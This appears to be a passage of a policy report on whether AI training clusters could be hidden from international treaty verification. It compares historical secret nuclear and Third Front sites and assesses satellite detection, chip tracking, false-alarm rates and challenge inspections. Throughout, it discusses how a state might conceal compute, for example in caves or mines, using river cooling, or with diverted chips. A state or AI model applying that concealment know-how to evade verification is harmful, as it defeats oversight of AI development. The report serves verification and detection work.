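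Finding the tunnels empty did not rule out a reactor. The U.S. Department of State said in a briefing on 28 May that construction had not reached the stage at which relevant equipment would be expected. The measurements were more useful. According to FAS's *Kumchangni*, experts concluded in June that the site's size and layout were unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and that it was not well designed for extracting plutonium, but that North Korea could make it suitable with substantial modifications. A second team visited in May 2000 and found the site unchanged, according to Washington File's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

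The visits did not establish what the tunnels were for. According to the Arms Control Association, North Korean officials had said the site served national security. A defector claimed it was an exhaust outlet for an underground uranium plant about 30 km away, which is hard to believe because the duct would have to be that long. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) lists a place called Kumchang-ni, another spelling of the name, as a probable test site for conventional explosives used in nuclear weapons development. It is unclear whether the tunnels had anything to do with such tests.

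Kumchang-ri is particularly relevant to hidden data centers because the clues there were much the same as those someone would look for today if they suspected a hidden cluster. FAS gives the excavation as 400,000 cubic meters, within the range of the combined estimate for the 100 MW example. The site also had a substation, dams, a pipeline, and a large workforce in a remote area. Despite these clues, the tunnel complex turned out to be mostly bare.

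### The military complex near Beijing

The Financial Times reported on 30 January 2025 that China was building a large military complex about 30 km southwest of Beijing, which American intelligence officials believed would become a wartime command center. Taiwan News says the site covers 1,500 acres (about 6 square kilometers) and that work apparently started in mid-2024. The public therefore learned of it quickly, after about seven months, but a construction site this large near the capital would be hard to miss. The reports do not explain what first drew American officials' attention to it.

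The construction is visible, but its purpose is inferred. Renny Babiarz, a former imagery analyst for the American government, told the newspaper that he saw several possible underground facilities and passageways but needed more information to assess them fully. Global Construction Review's *China building doomsday fortress 10 times bigger than Pentagon* quotes a former intelligence official who thought, based on the site's size and partly buried design, that it would replace a Cold War command center in the nearby Western Hills.

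Other evidence is mixed. AsiaNews' *A military command centre 10 times larger than the Pentagon* (2025) reports tight security and a ban on drones and photographs. Taiwan News says nobody had seen a military presence at the site. A Taiwanese researcher cited in UNN's *China builds huge new military command center in Beijing* suggested the site might be an administrative complex or a training center. A command bunker seems the most likely explanation, but the published images do not rule out the others.

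More recent images show construction progress but don't establish the site's purpose. Al Jazeera's *مدينة عسكرية قرب بكين* (2026) describes concrete buildings where villages and farmland had stood in January 2023. Roofing advanced between January and April 2026, and fewer cranes remained on 1 April. Images taken before the roofing may be among the best evidence outsiders will get of the layout underneath, as similar images were at Natanz.

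In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster speculates that the complex could hide data centers for developing artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American research organization, argues that the site has plenty of room and that its stated purpose would explain the guards. He adds that a nearby lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat.

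Webster also says his preliminary, non-specialist review found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there. He correctly points out that a secret program would try to hide such evidence, but this means that finding nothing would be consistent with his theory whether or not the computers existed.

His size comparison is misleading. He says the complex is far bigger than a planned Meta data center in Louisiana, which he puts at about 92 acres. That figure matches the planned floor area of Meta's buildings, 4 million square feet, but the land around them covers about 2,250 acres. The Beijing site is still large enough for the 1 GW example, which would need about 200,000 square meters of floor, or 3 percent of the site's area. But many other Chinese military and industrial sites have as much room, so size does little to distinguish this one.

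The lake would also hide the heat less well than Webster suggests. Scaling up the earlier calculation for a calm lake 35 meters deep implies that the 1 GW example would warm the water by about 5°C on average, and by about 16°C when a warm layer forms in summer. A thermal satellite could easily detect that warming. An analyst could also test the idea by looking for a new high-voltage line and a substation larger than a command center should need.

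### Facilities that nobody found

Like Grimes's list of exposed secrets, the record of underground facilities includes only those that have been found, so it is little help in estimating what proportion stay hidden. Six exposed sites could be six out of seven or six out of a hundred. The Korean tunnels are unusual because defectors provided a separate, though unreliable, estimate of the total.

Known cases also understate how long sites stay secret, because they leave out the sites that no one has found yet. Suppose a state started ten sites ten years ago, and each had a 10 percent chance of being discovered each year. Outsiders could expect to have found six or seven of them by now, after an average of 4.6 years. Once all ten had been found, the average would be about ten years.

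Analysts can find old tunnels even at sites they have watched for decades. 38 North's *Underground Areas Identified at the Yongbyon Nuclear Facility* (2019) describes two previously unidentified underground complexes inside the nuclear center's security perimeter. Analysts recognized them from tunnel entrances and spoil piles, which had become much less obvious over time. They could not determine either complex's purpose from images.

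38 North's *More Underground Facilities Near Yongbyon* (2020) describes another site nearby, where images showed little or no activity at the tunnels. The facility could have been temporary, or North Korea could have found it unsuitable after building it. Governments may have known about all three sites much earlier, but the public learned of them only after the most visible construction was over.

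Secrecy also hides successful searches. American officials knew about Fordow for years before they announced it, and they may know of other sites they have never mentioned. False alarms are probably also missing from the record, because an agency that drops a suspicion has no reason to publish it. The public learned about Kumchang-ri through a leak. Other underground sites became public when their owners revealed them, as China did when it declassified Plant 816 in 2002.

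These gaps make it impossible to calculate a reliable detection rate from past cases. The cases do suggest that finding a site and identifying its purpose usually take different kinds of evidence. Satellites photographed the digging at Kumchang-ri and near Beijing, but the photographs could not show what either site was for. At Natanz, images narrowed the exiles' announcement to a specific suspicion, which a visit confirmed. Parties to a treaty would have been wrong about Kumchang-ri if they had treated suspicion as proof, and would have acted late at Fordow if they had waited for proof.

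### How far the nuclear cases apply to AI

Enrichment plants use far less electricity than AI clusters. Engineers measure their output in separative work units, or SWU, and Iran's early centrifuges produced roughly 1 SWU each per year. Modern plants use about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU. If an older design needed 300, including support equipment, Fordow's planned 3,000 centrifuges would draw an average of

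3,000 × 300 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 100 kW

which is a thousandth of the 100 MW example. Iran planned about 50,000 centrifuges for Natanz, which would have drawn about 1.7 MW on the same assumptions. The 1 GW example would use almost 600 times as much.

Natanz is an especially useful comparison because its buried halls are large. Common estimates put the two main halls at 50,000 to 65,000 square meters in total, which could hold an AI site of 250 to 325 MW at the floor ratio for dense data centers. An analyst who saw only the excavation might confuse the two kinds of facility, but the AI site would need a high-voltage connection and a way to release well over a hundred times as much heat.

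Power lines and heat therefore played little part in exposing the two Iranian plants, so these cases don't show how well those signatures would reveal a hidden cluster. The same signatures should make a 1 GW site much easier to find than Fordow. A plutonium reactor is more similar to a cluster because it also needs a lot of cooling. Analysts thought Kumchang-ri might house a reactor in the 200-megawatt class, which would release at least twice as much heat as the 100 MW example. The dams and pipeline seemed to fit that idea, but there was no reactor, so the case doesn't show whether a satellite could have detected the heat.

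Nuclear sites are easier to identify than computing sites because nuclear work can leave traces in dust and air that computing does not. Inspectors can collect dust and find particles of enriched uranium, sometimes years after the work that produced them. Plutonium production releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that can drift across borders. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Reportedly Operating Secret Nuclear Facility* (2003) relays a report that American officials suspected a second North Korean plant because some krypton readings did not seem to come from Yongbyon. The evidence was inconclusive, but it pointed to plutonium production.

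There is also less time to detect an AI project. Fordow became public about three years after construction resumed in 2006, and the earlier example allowed the same amount of time for building a cluster and training a model. Rival governments knew about Fordow before the public did, but were unsure of its purpose for part of that period. At Kumchang-ri, just arranging the visit took nine months after the story broke, long enough for a state to complete many training runs.

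Inspectors would also learn less from visiting a suspected AI site than a suspected nuclear site. The team at Kumchang-ri could largely rule out a reactor by measuring the tunnels, because a reactor needs rooms of a certain size and shape. Inspectors who found a tunnel full of accelerators would know it was a data center but would still have to work out what the chips had been computing.

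## China's Third Front as a precedent

Between 1964 and 1980, China built much of its new heavy and military industry in remote mountain areas in a secret campaign called the Third Front. The campaign shows how much a Chinese government was once willing to spend to protect and hide factories. It also left several sites inside mountains, at least one with enough floor space for a large AI cluster.

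### Moving industry inland

In April 1964 the general staff of the Chinese military reported that most of the country's industry was in 14 large coastal cities, which were exposed to air raids or a nuclear strike. According to *Mao's Third Front* (Meyskens 2020), Mao Zedong responded by proposing to divide China into three zones. The First Front included the coast, the Second Front lay behind it, and the Third Front was in the southwest, where the country could keep producing weapons and steel if it lost the coast.

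Several of Mao's colleagues wanted to keep investing in farming and coastal industry. They fully backed him only in August 1964, when the United States began bombing North Vietnam after the Gulf of Tonkin incident and they feared China would be next. On 19 August, senior officials issued rules that barred new industrial projects in 15 large cities and required builders to hide all new projects in the mountains.

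Border clashes with the Soviet Union set off a second wave of construction in 1969, with hundreds of new projects in central and northwestern China. According to Made in China Journal, the campaign slowed in 1972 as relations with the United States improved, but finishing existing projects still took about a third of the national construction budget until the late 1970s. Sichuan was the core of the southwestern zone. *The Third Front* (Naughton 1988) puts the province's share of national investment at 7.5 percent in 1963–65, 13.3 percent in 1966–70 and 7.9 percent in 1971–75.

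Meyskens estimates that the campaign mobilized about 15 million workers. Nearly 400 state enterprises moved from coastal cities to secret mountain sites. He puts the cost at 20.5 billion yuan and says this was more than China spent on its First Five-Year Plan and the Great Leap Forward combined. The Five-Year Plan alone cost over 50 billion yuan, so 20.5 billion is probably a misprint for 205 billion.

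The ministry in charge of nuclear weapons told planners to choose sites "near mountains, scattered and concealed", which usually meant a valley between mountains. *The “Third Front” after Sixty Years* (Naughton, 2024) says builders put some projects underground or in caves, and some factories on the outskirts of towns. The campaign as a whole is therefore a precedent for remote industry more than for underground industry.

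### Plant 816

China tried to put a whole plutonium complex inside a mountain at Plant 816, near Fuling in Chongqing. Zhang reconstructs the plant's history from Chinese publications in *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (2017). China's first plutonium reactor stood in the open at Jiuquan, in the Gobi Desert. In 1966 the government decided to build Plant 816 in caves as a backup, with a reactor and a plant to extract plutonium from the reactor's used fuel.

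Crews started work in February 1967, but the extremely hard rock slowed them. The government suspended the project in June 1982 and canceled it two years later. By then workers had finished about 85 percent of the civil engineering and installed more than 60 percent of the equipment, but they never loaded fuel. More than 60,000 soldiers and scientists had taken part.

The project cost about 740 million yuan. Zhang converts this to $110 million in 2017 dollars. That figure matches the 2017 exchange rate with no adjustment for inflation, so the real cost was much higher.

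The caves have an area of 104,000 square meters, slightly less than the chambers at Lefdal. The main hall is about 70 meters high and has nine levels, or roughly 8 meters per level. If the area includes every level and the other rooms are about as tall, the volume is

104,000 m² × 8 m ≈ 830,000 m³

If the area excludes access passages, Intacture's factor of 2.2 would raise the excavated volume to about 1.8 million cubic meters. Digging Plant 816 would then have produced two to five times as much rock as the combined estimate for the 100 MW example.

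That averages 55,000 to 120,000 cubic meters a year over the 15 years before the suspension. Four modern tunnel crews working at the pace assumed earlier would remove about 490,000 a year. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because workers at Plant 816 spent part of those years lining the caves and installing equipment. Even so, the plant's schedule is a poor guide to how long a similar project would take today.

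### Surface plants finished first

By 1968 the government no longer wanted to wait for Plant 816. Soviet troops had occupied Czechoslovakia that August. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the border in March 1969, leaders in Beijing feared that Moscow would carry out "surgical strikes" on their nuclear facilities. They rushed to build another backup, Plant 821, above ground near Guangyuan in Sichuan. Its reactor started up in December 1973, just over four years after construction began.

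| Nuclear project | Setting | Construction began | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heping enrichment plant (814), Sichuan | Surface, in a mountain valley | 1966 | Operating from June 1970 |
| Guangyuan plutonium complex (821), Sichuan | Surface, beside a river | October 1969 | Reactor running from December 1973 |
| Plant 816, Fuling | Inside a mountain | February 1967 | Never finished |
| Plant 827, near Yichang, Hubei | Two reactors in caves | December 1970 | Never finished |

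Zhang lists another underground reactor from the period that China failed to finish, at a university research center outside Beijing. Geology only partly explains these failures. The government moved more of Jiuquan's staff to Guangyuan than to Plant 816, and it ended the underground projects after deciding that a major war was unlikely. A reactor is also harder to build than a data hall.

Still, when Chinese leaders most feared an attack on their nuclear program, they chose the surface plant that could be built faster over the better protected one. A government racing to train an AI model could face the same choice.

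### What foreign intelligence knew

American analysts were already looking for secret Chinese sites when the Third Front campaign began. The U.S. State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63* (July 1963) says recent aerial photographs had revealed a number of nuclear and missile facilities but that the remaining gaps were "substantial". Tips helped analysts decide where to look. The CIA's *Search for Guided Missile/Nuclear Energy Activity, Chang-Chih, China* (1965) is one of several reports on areas where other sources had noticed military engineers.

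The United States knew about the Heping plant by 1972. The plant enriches uranium by gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers and uses a lot of electricity. Its builders chose flat land surrounded by mountains beside the Dadu River, which supplied cooling water. Two years after the plant started, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that it could produce 750 to 2,950 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, which Zhang converts to 145,000 to 569,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. Even the low end of that estimate was too high, because the plant reached its design capacity of 110,000 SWU a year only in about 1975.

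Independent researchers knew much less. In 1988 Naughton quoted the Chinese nuclear ministry as saying that it had begun a rear base in 1966 and put it into production around 1970. Those dates match the Heping plant, but Naughton thought the base might be in western Hunan or southwestern Hubei, hundreds of kilometers to the east. As late as 2011, Zhang's paper *China's HEU and Plutonium Production and Stocks* dated the start of the Heping plant to 1975, five years too late.

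Outsiders also misjudged the power of the Guangyuan reactor. Analysts long assumed that it produced about 250 MW of heat, but Chinese publications later gave its design power as 600 MW. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Estimates of Chinese Pu and HEU Production*, its own upper estimate of China's plutonium had allowed for a considerably larger reactor than Zhang assumed at the time. Zhang later accepted the 600 MW figure.

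Cooling equipment can leave just as much uncertainty. Zhang measured the Jiuquan reactor's six cooling towers on satellite images and found that each could have been designed to release between 14 and 140 MW, so the six together could have released between 84 and 840 MW. An analyst estimating a cluster's power from the width of its towers alone would have the same problem.

The status of the Guangyuan reactor is still in dispute. Zhang says that it probably closed in the mid-1980s and that decommissioning work at the complex began after 1990. *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, reports signs that the reactor may have run much more recently, or that China may have prepared it to run again. The Institute calls it "an enigma", even though the reactor is on the surface and the Institute had both ordinary and thermal satellite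 images.

American analysts also found sites without learning what they were for. A CIA catalog of installations in Gansu, a northwestern province that was part of the Third Front, has separate categories for nuclear facilities, industry and "unidentified installations". The CIA's *Chinese Industry From Air* explains that analysts could easily recognize some industries by distinctive features of their plants, but usually needed reports from the ground as well.

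American analysts may have been late to discover other sites. Unredacted's *Locations of Chinese Underground Command Centers Revealed* (2012) reports that in October 1984 American imagery analysts described a "newly identified" command center in a large underground complex beneath a mountain just west of Beijing. The complex was not a Third Front factory, though China was building shelters under its big cities in the same period. Without knowing when construction began, we can't tell how long the complex had gone unnoticed.

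Burr (2000), in *The Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program*, reviews declassified American documents from 1964 to 1972 and finds that analysts tracked Chinese nuclear and missile tests well but missed the 1966 deployment of the Dong Feng-2, a medium-range missile. In 1972 the Defense Intelligence Agency still thought China had never intended to deploy it. A nuclear test sends out seismic waves and fallout that sensors in other countries can pick up, but a mobile missile parked in a shelter does not, and an AI training run is more like the missile.

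It is unclear whether American intelligence noticed Plant 816 while it was under construction. The 1972 estimate Zhang cites is about the enrichment plants, and most of the documents in Burr's collection are about tests and missiles. In 2000 most American reports on China's nuclear program were still secret, so neither work is evidence that analysts missed the site.

### The cost of remote factories

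Every remote site needed its own roads, power and water. By about 1973 the builders of Plant 827 had laid a dedicated railroad and a 97-kilometer paved road through the mountains and built a huge freight depot. Local governments had started work on the electricity supply before construction of the plant began. Zhang's 2016 satellite image doesn't show the unfinished caves, but a new road and railroad of that size would have been hard to hide even from 1970s satellites.

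Scattering the factories multiplied these costs. The No. 2 Automobile Works, in Hubei, spread its workshops over several mountain valleys and produced very few trucks there. It eventually moved to Wuhan, a major city. The local water at a bearing factory in Gansu was contaminated, so trucks had to bring in drinking water. Building the railroad from Chengdu to Kunming killed 2,100 workers, and engineers later abandoned about a quarter of the original route.

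Naughton (2024) says many Third Front plants produced nothing, and others assembled tiny batches of goods by hand. By 1985 some factories had begun moving out of the mountains. He recalls reading a Chinese economist in 1982 who complained that the country had wasted 100 billion yuan on the campaign.

Naughton also argues that the factories never provided any concrete military benefit. The campaign's defenders in China usually argue that it showed the country was ready to fight a long war. That claim is hard to test, because if no invasion came, the factories would look useless whether or not they had helped to deter one. The economic losses are much better documented than any deterrent effect.

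### Later uses of the sites

Some Third Front sites are still in use. The Heping plant was still enriching uranium in 2017, and its capacity had roughly doubled since the 1970s. Plant 816 became a chemical company that makes fertilizer. China declassified the plant in 2002 and opened part of the caves to domestic tourists in 2010.

Old Third Front caves could in principle house computers, though Tencent's tunnels in Guizhou are not an example of such reuse, since they combine natural caves with new excavation. At the floor ratios for dense data centers, the 104,000 square meters at Plant 816 would be enough for 430 to 520 MW, more than four times the 100 MW example. The plant's caves lie beside a tributary of the Yangtze, and its reactor would have produced 600 MW of heat, so the designers must have planned for a large cooling system. That system never ran at full load, and a cluster would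 need new power and cooling equipment.

Plant 816 would be a poor place to hide a compute site because its location is public and a 150-meter stack still stands on top of the mountain. Less famous caves would be better candidates because their entrances and roads may be decades old and, as with converted mines, reusing them might produce no new spoil.

### How far the comparison holds

The Third Front is good evidence that a Chinese government was once willing to accept enormous costs to hide and protect industry. But this was under Mao, when leaders thought a major war could be close, and the effort shrank as that fear faded. Whether today's government would pay as much to hide an AI cluster depends on how likely it thinks an attack is.

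The campaign also shows that millions of people can work on a secret program without exposing it as a whole. Grimes's formula predicts that a program with the campaign's 15 million participants is virtually certain to be exposed within ten years, even at his lower leak rate. Yet the phrase "Third Front construction" did not appear in the People's Daily until January 1978, more than 13 years after the campaign began. Newspapers had reported on individual projects without saying that they belonged to a larger program.

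In 1982 Naughton pieced the program together from these scattered references. He made an index card for each firm that a Chinese publication linked to the Third Front, and soon had more than a hundred. Similar work with today's permits, job advertisements and equipment orders would be much faster. However, the people who built the Third Front lived in a closed country with few foreign contacts, so their silence is weak evidence of how well workers in modern China would keep a secret.

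Most Third Front factories used far less electricity than a modern AI cluster, but the Heping plant came fairly close to the smaller example. If it needed about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, typical of efficient American plants of the same type, its average load at design capacity was

110,000 × 2,500 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 31 MW

By 2004 the Heping enrichment plant had a capacity of 230,000 SWU a year, which would take about 66 MW. The Guangyuan reactor was designed to release six times as much heat as the 100 MW example, and its cooling water went straight back into the river. China therefore ran secret plants with comparable power use and heat output in its mountains half a century ago. American intelligence found at least Heping, but it is not publicly known whether power lines or heat helped.

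Hiding construction was much easier in the 1960s. American photographic satellites returned their film to Earth in capsules, so weeks could pass between usable images of a site. Zhang notes that thick fog often covers the Fuling area and would have helped hide Plant 816 from these satellites. Today's radar satellites can image the ground through fog.

Commercial high-resolution satellite images have greatly helped independent groups study secret nuclear sites since 1999, according to the Nautilus Institute's *China's Nuclear Forces*. In February 2026, the New York Times article *Deep in China's Mountains, a Nuclear Revival Takes Shape* used satellite images to show new bunkers and a complex full of pipes in a Sichuan valley. The pipes suggested that the complex handles highly hazardous materials. An AI cluster in the same valley would have fewer distinctive features.

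## How large a hidden site could be: published estimates and their limits

Published estimates of how large a hidden AI site could be are extrapolated from ordinary surface buildings or from counts of chips that researchers can't trace, rather than from searches for hidden data centers. They rely on judgment for the rest.

### From 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents

Koopmanschap and Barten give the most specific figures. They estimate that outsiders could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 MW) if the owners did not try to disguise them. If the owners did try, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site with 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

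The 100 MW example is near the top of that range, with 70,000 H100s, or 115,000 H100-equivalents if it used GB300 racks. The 1 GW example is about ten times too large to fall within the range.

Sites in this range could do a lot of training. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents would perform 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would ban training runs above a fixed size, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would take about eight years to reach the highest limit, but one with 100,000 would take nine and a half months.

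One of the eight, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes monitoring starting at the computing speed of 16 H100s. A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning can hold 100 H100s, and satellites cannot single it out.

The lower figure of 10,000 depends largely on cooling equipment. A 10 MW data center usually has cooling towers or large chillers but can fit in a building of 2,000 square meters. Cooling towers would look unusual beside a building that small. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American survey in which 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A 1 MW data center can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket.

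This comparison doesn't work for a site inside a mountain, which has no building to compare with its cooling equipment. Cooling towers next to a tunnel entrance might look even stranger, but a site that discharges its heat into a large river may have no towers and barely warm the water.

The figures will also change as chips improve. Satellites detect buildings and cooling equipment, whose size depends on a site's power use, while treaties usually limit computing. With GB300 racks, 10 MW already supports about 11,500 H100-equivalents. A search that found every site above 10 MW would therefore miss sites with more and more computing capacity.

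### Clymer's image classifier

The evidence that satellites can find sites above 10 MW comes from one test in 2025, for which Joshua Clymer built an image classifier to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier found every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

The number of large sites in the test was not reported. A program that finds all n sites in a test could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. With 30 sites, that would be about one in ten.

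Four small sites are also too few to establish a lower limit. A program that found half of such sites would still miss all four one time in 16. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might also detect sites in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

They also omit the false alarm rate, which is how often the program mistook other buildings for data centers. This rate matters because a program that labeled every building a data center would find all the data centers without distinguishing them from other buildings.

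For underground sites, the bigger problem is that Clymer tested the program on surface buildings. A converted mine might show only a tunnel entrance, a substation and some pipes. The program's perfect score above 10 MW is no evidence that it would recognize such a site, even one as large as the 1 GW example.

### What Epoch AI has found

Epoch AI's catalog is a broader test of what public information can reveal. The researchers collect news reports, company documents and existing databases, then use AI tools to search permits and other texts for exact addresses. They also check satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. Free Sentinel-2 images show when crews clear the land and put up buildings, and sharper images show the equipment.

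According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch has located data centers that hold about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or roughly 3 million. Most of the rest are probably in ordinary data centers that Epoch hasn't catalogued, rather than in hidden ones. Epoch concentrated on the largest sites, and its other work traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them.

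Epoch acknowledges these gaps. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that some sites will be "so obscure" that no news, rumors or databases mention them, and adds that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI compute.

The 15 percent figure is a poor measure of what a government could find. A major power has its own satellites, informants and intercepted communications, and can order companies under its control to hand over records. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop and use ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally. This suggests it considers their present methods inadequate, but outsiders can't check whether they are.

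The figure could also overstate how well public information can reveal secret sites. Epoch usually starts from a permit, a news report or a company announcement, and a secret site might have none of these.

### Counting chips

A hidden site can't hold more chips than its owner can obtain. Of the 4.5 million chips Epoch couldn't trace to a company, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further research could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit doesn't rule out the 1 GW example, which would need 700,000 H100s or 460,000 of the newer GPUs.

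The limit is also weaker than it looks, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. If a state persuaded companies to divert 1 percent of the 15.7 million traced chips, it would have 157,000, more than twice as many as the 100 MW example needs. Inspectors would have to count the chips in declared data centers to detect the diversion.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published AI 2040, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The group estimates that a well-run Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before an agreement, could obtain 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. A discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post, quotes this estimate.

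The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than in the 1 GW example, but it doesn't account for the chance of later detection. It is also the total for all the diverted chips, which a state could spread over 150 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. Many members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects, and *Additional research for Plan A* describes their remaining uncertainty as substantial.

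### Underground, underwater or in a warehouse

Teague and colleagues examined the seabed as a place where a state could hide a cluster. They estimate that 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw 150 to 200 MW and fill 75 to 100 steel capsules. They conclude that underground sites and disguised industrial buildings are more likely ways to evade a treaty than seabed sites.

One reason is that construction is harder to hide underwater than in a mine. Only about 14 to 17 countries can design and build full-sized submarines, which require pressure vessels similar to those an underwater cluster would need. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables the cluster would need. Analysts can track both the shipyards and the ships, whereas a mine operator can pass off the construction as ordinary mining work.

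Repairs are the other main reason, since a broken machine in a sealed capsule stays broken until a ship raises it.

Teague and colleagues think an ordinary industrial building would be even easier, because deliveries and staff would attract little attention. They concede that a finished site may be easier to detect on land than on the seabed, but expect the difficulty of hiding marine construction to outweigh this. They make the comparison briefly and don't calculate the chance of detecting a land site.

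Scher and Thiergart also doubt that satellites can reliably tell data centers from other industrial buildings, though they suggest that cooling equipment may help. A state that cared only about secrecy might therefore choose a warehouse. A site inside a mountain makes more sense if the state also wants protection from attack.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detection method produces many false alarms when hidden sites are rare. Suppose a country has 5,000 mines, tunnels and military sites that could house a cluster, and 10 of them do. A search of satellite images correctly flags 90 percent of the hidden sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. The expected numbers are

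10 × 0.90 = 9 true alarms

4,990 × 0.05 ≈ 250 false alarms

Only about 3 percent of the flagged sites would contain a cluster. The number of flagged sites also wouldn't show whether the country was hiding anything, because a country with no hidden sites would have about 250 flagged, give or take 15 by chance, compared with 259 for a country with ten.

A second clue helps a great deal if it's independent, meaning that an innocent site that triggers the first clue is no more likely than any other to trigger the second. The calculation is simplest with odds, the ratio of hidden to innocent sites. Each clue multiplies the odds by its detection rate divided by its false alarm rate:

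0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18

The table assumes that every clue is equally good.

| Clues required | Hidden sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Share of flagged sites that are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4,990 | 0.2% |
| One | 9 | 250 | 3% |
| Two | 8.1 | 12.5 | 39% |
| Three | 7.3 | 0.6 | 92% |

Independent clues are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten call satellite images and power records independent, but a working mine can have both large cooling equipment and a heavy, steady power load. If half of the 250 innocent sites also showed the second clue, 125 would remain, and only 6 percent of the flagged sites would be hidden clusters. Purchases of accelerators would be a better second clue, because a mine has little reason to buy thousands of them.

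Requiring more clues also means missing more sites. The chance of flagging all ten hidden sites is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, if one clue is required, and 4 percent if three are required. A single missed site could be enough for a forbidden training run, so a treaty partner may have to follow up on weak suspicions.

The 90 percent detection rate is probably too high for sites that a state has tried to hide. At 30 percent, the first search would find three of the ten sites and still produce 250 false alarms.

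### From suspicion to proof

A challenge inspection is a visit that one party to a treaty can demand at a site it finds suspicious, even an undeclared one. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows such visits, but no member requested one in its first 25 years. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, including the one by Harack and colleagues, would allow challenge inspections.

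Inspectors would struggle to visit all 259 sites flagged by one clue, many of which might be military bases, but visiting the 21 or so flagged by two clues would be more realistic. A treaty would need to settle access and deadlines in advance, because arranging a single visit to Kumchang-ri took nine months. With that much warning, an owner could remove the accelerators. Large transformers and cooling pipes would be harder to move, and finding them connected to empty halls would give inspectors reason to keep investigating.

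Inspectors might not need to see every room. If they could measure the power entering a base and check for generators, they could rule out a 100 MW cluster without learning much about the base's other work. Of the eight proposals, only Scher and Thiergart's includes vibration and other ground sensors. Koopmanschap and Barten regard these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search for hidden sites.

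Baker and colleagues warn that inspections would struggle to find well-hidden sites whose operators kept good security. Inspectors first need a location, and whistleblowers could help most by narrowing the search. Suppose an informant reports a hidden cluster in a district with 50 candidate sites, and analysts give the report a 50 percent chance of being right. Each candidate then has a 1 percent chance of being the site, five times higher than in the original search. A satellite alarm at one candidate would raise its chance to 15 percent, and a second independent clue would raise it to 77 percent.

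Informants need a safe way to contact foreign inspectors and protection for themselves and their families afterwards. Five of the eight proposals include whistleblower protections. A treaty could also fund rewards, though these might encourage false reports.

Supplier records could provide another lead. Baker and colleagues point out that data centers contain many specialized components besides AI chips. An order for dozens of liquid-cooling cabinets for an old mine would be suspicious even if the buyer had smuggled the chips. At the site, inspectors could compare the chips' serial numbers with the manufacturers' sales records to learn who had bought them and whether anyone had declared them.

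What counts as proof of a violation depends on the treaty. If the treaty banned only certain training runs, finding accelerators would not prove a violation, and the operator might have erased the records of what those accelerators had computed. If the treaty required owners to declare every large cluster, an undeclared one would be a violation whatever it had computed.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international agreement to restrict AI development, is confident that such measures would work in combination. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* calls it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep an operation spread over many sites secret. But nobody has tested these measures together against a hidden cluster. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which catalogs 28 ways to check compliance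 with limits on AI research, ranks them only by informally weighing their costs and benefits.
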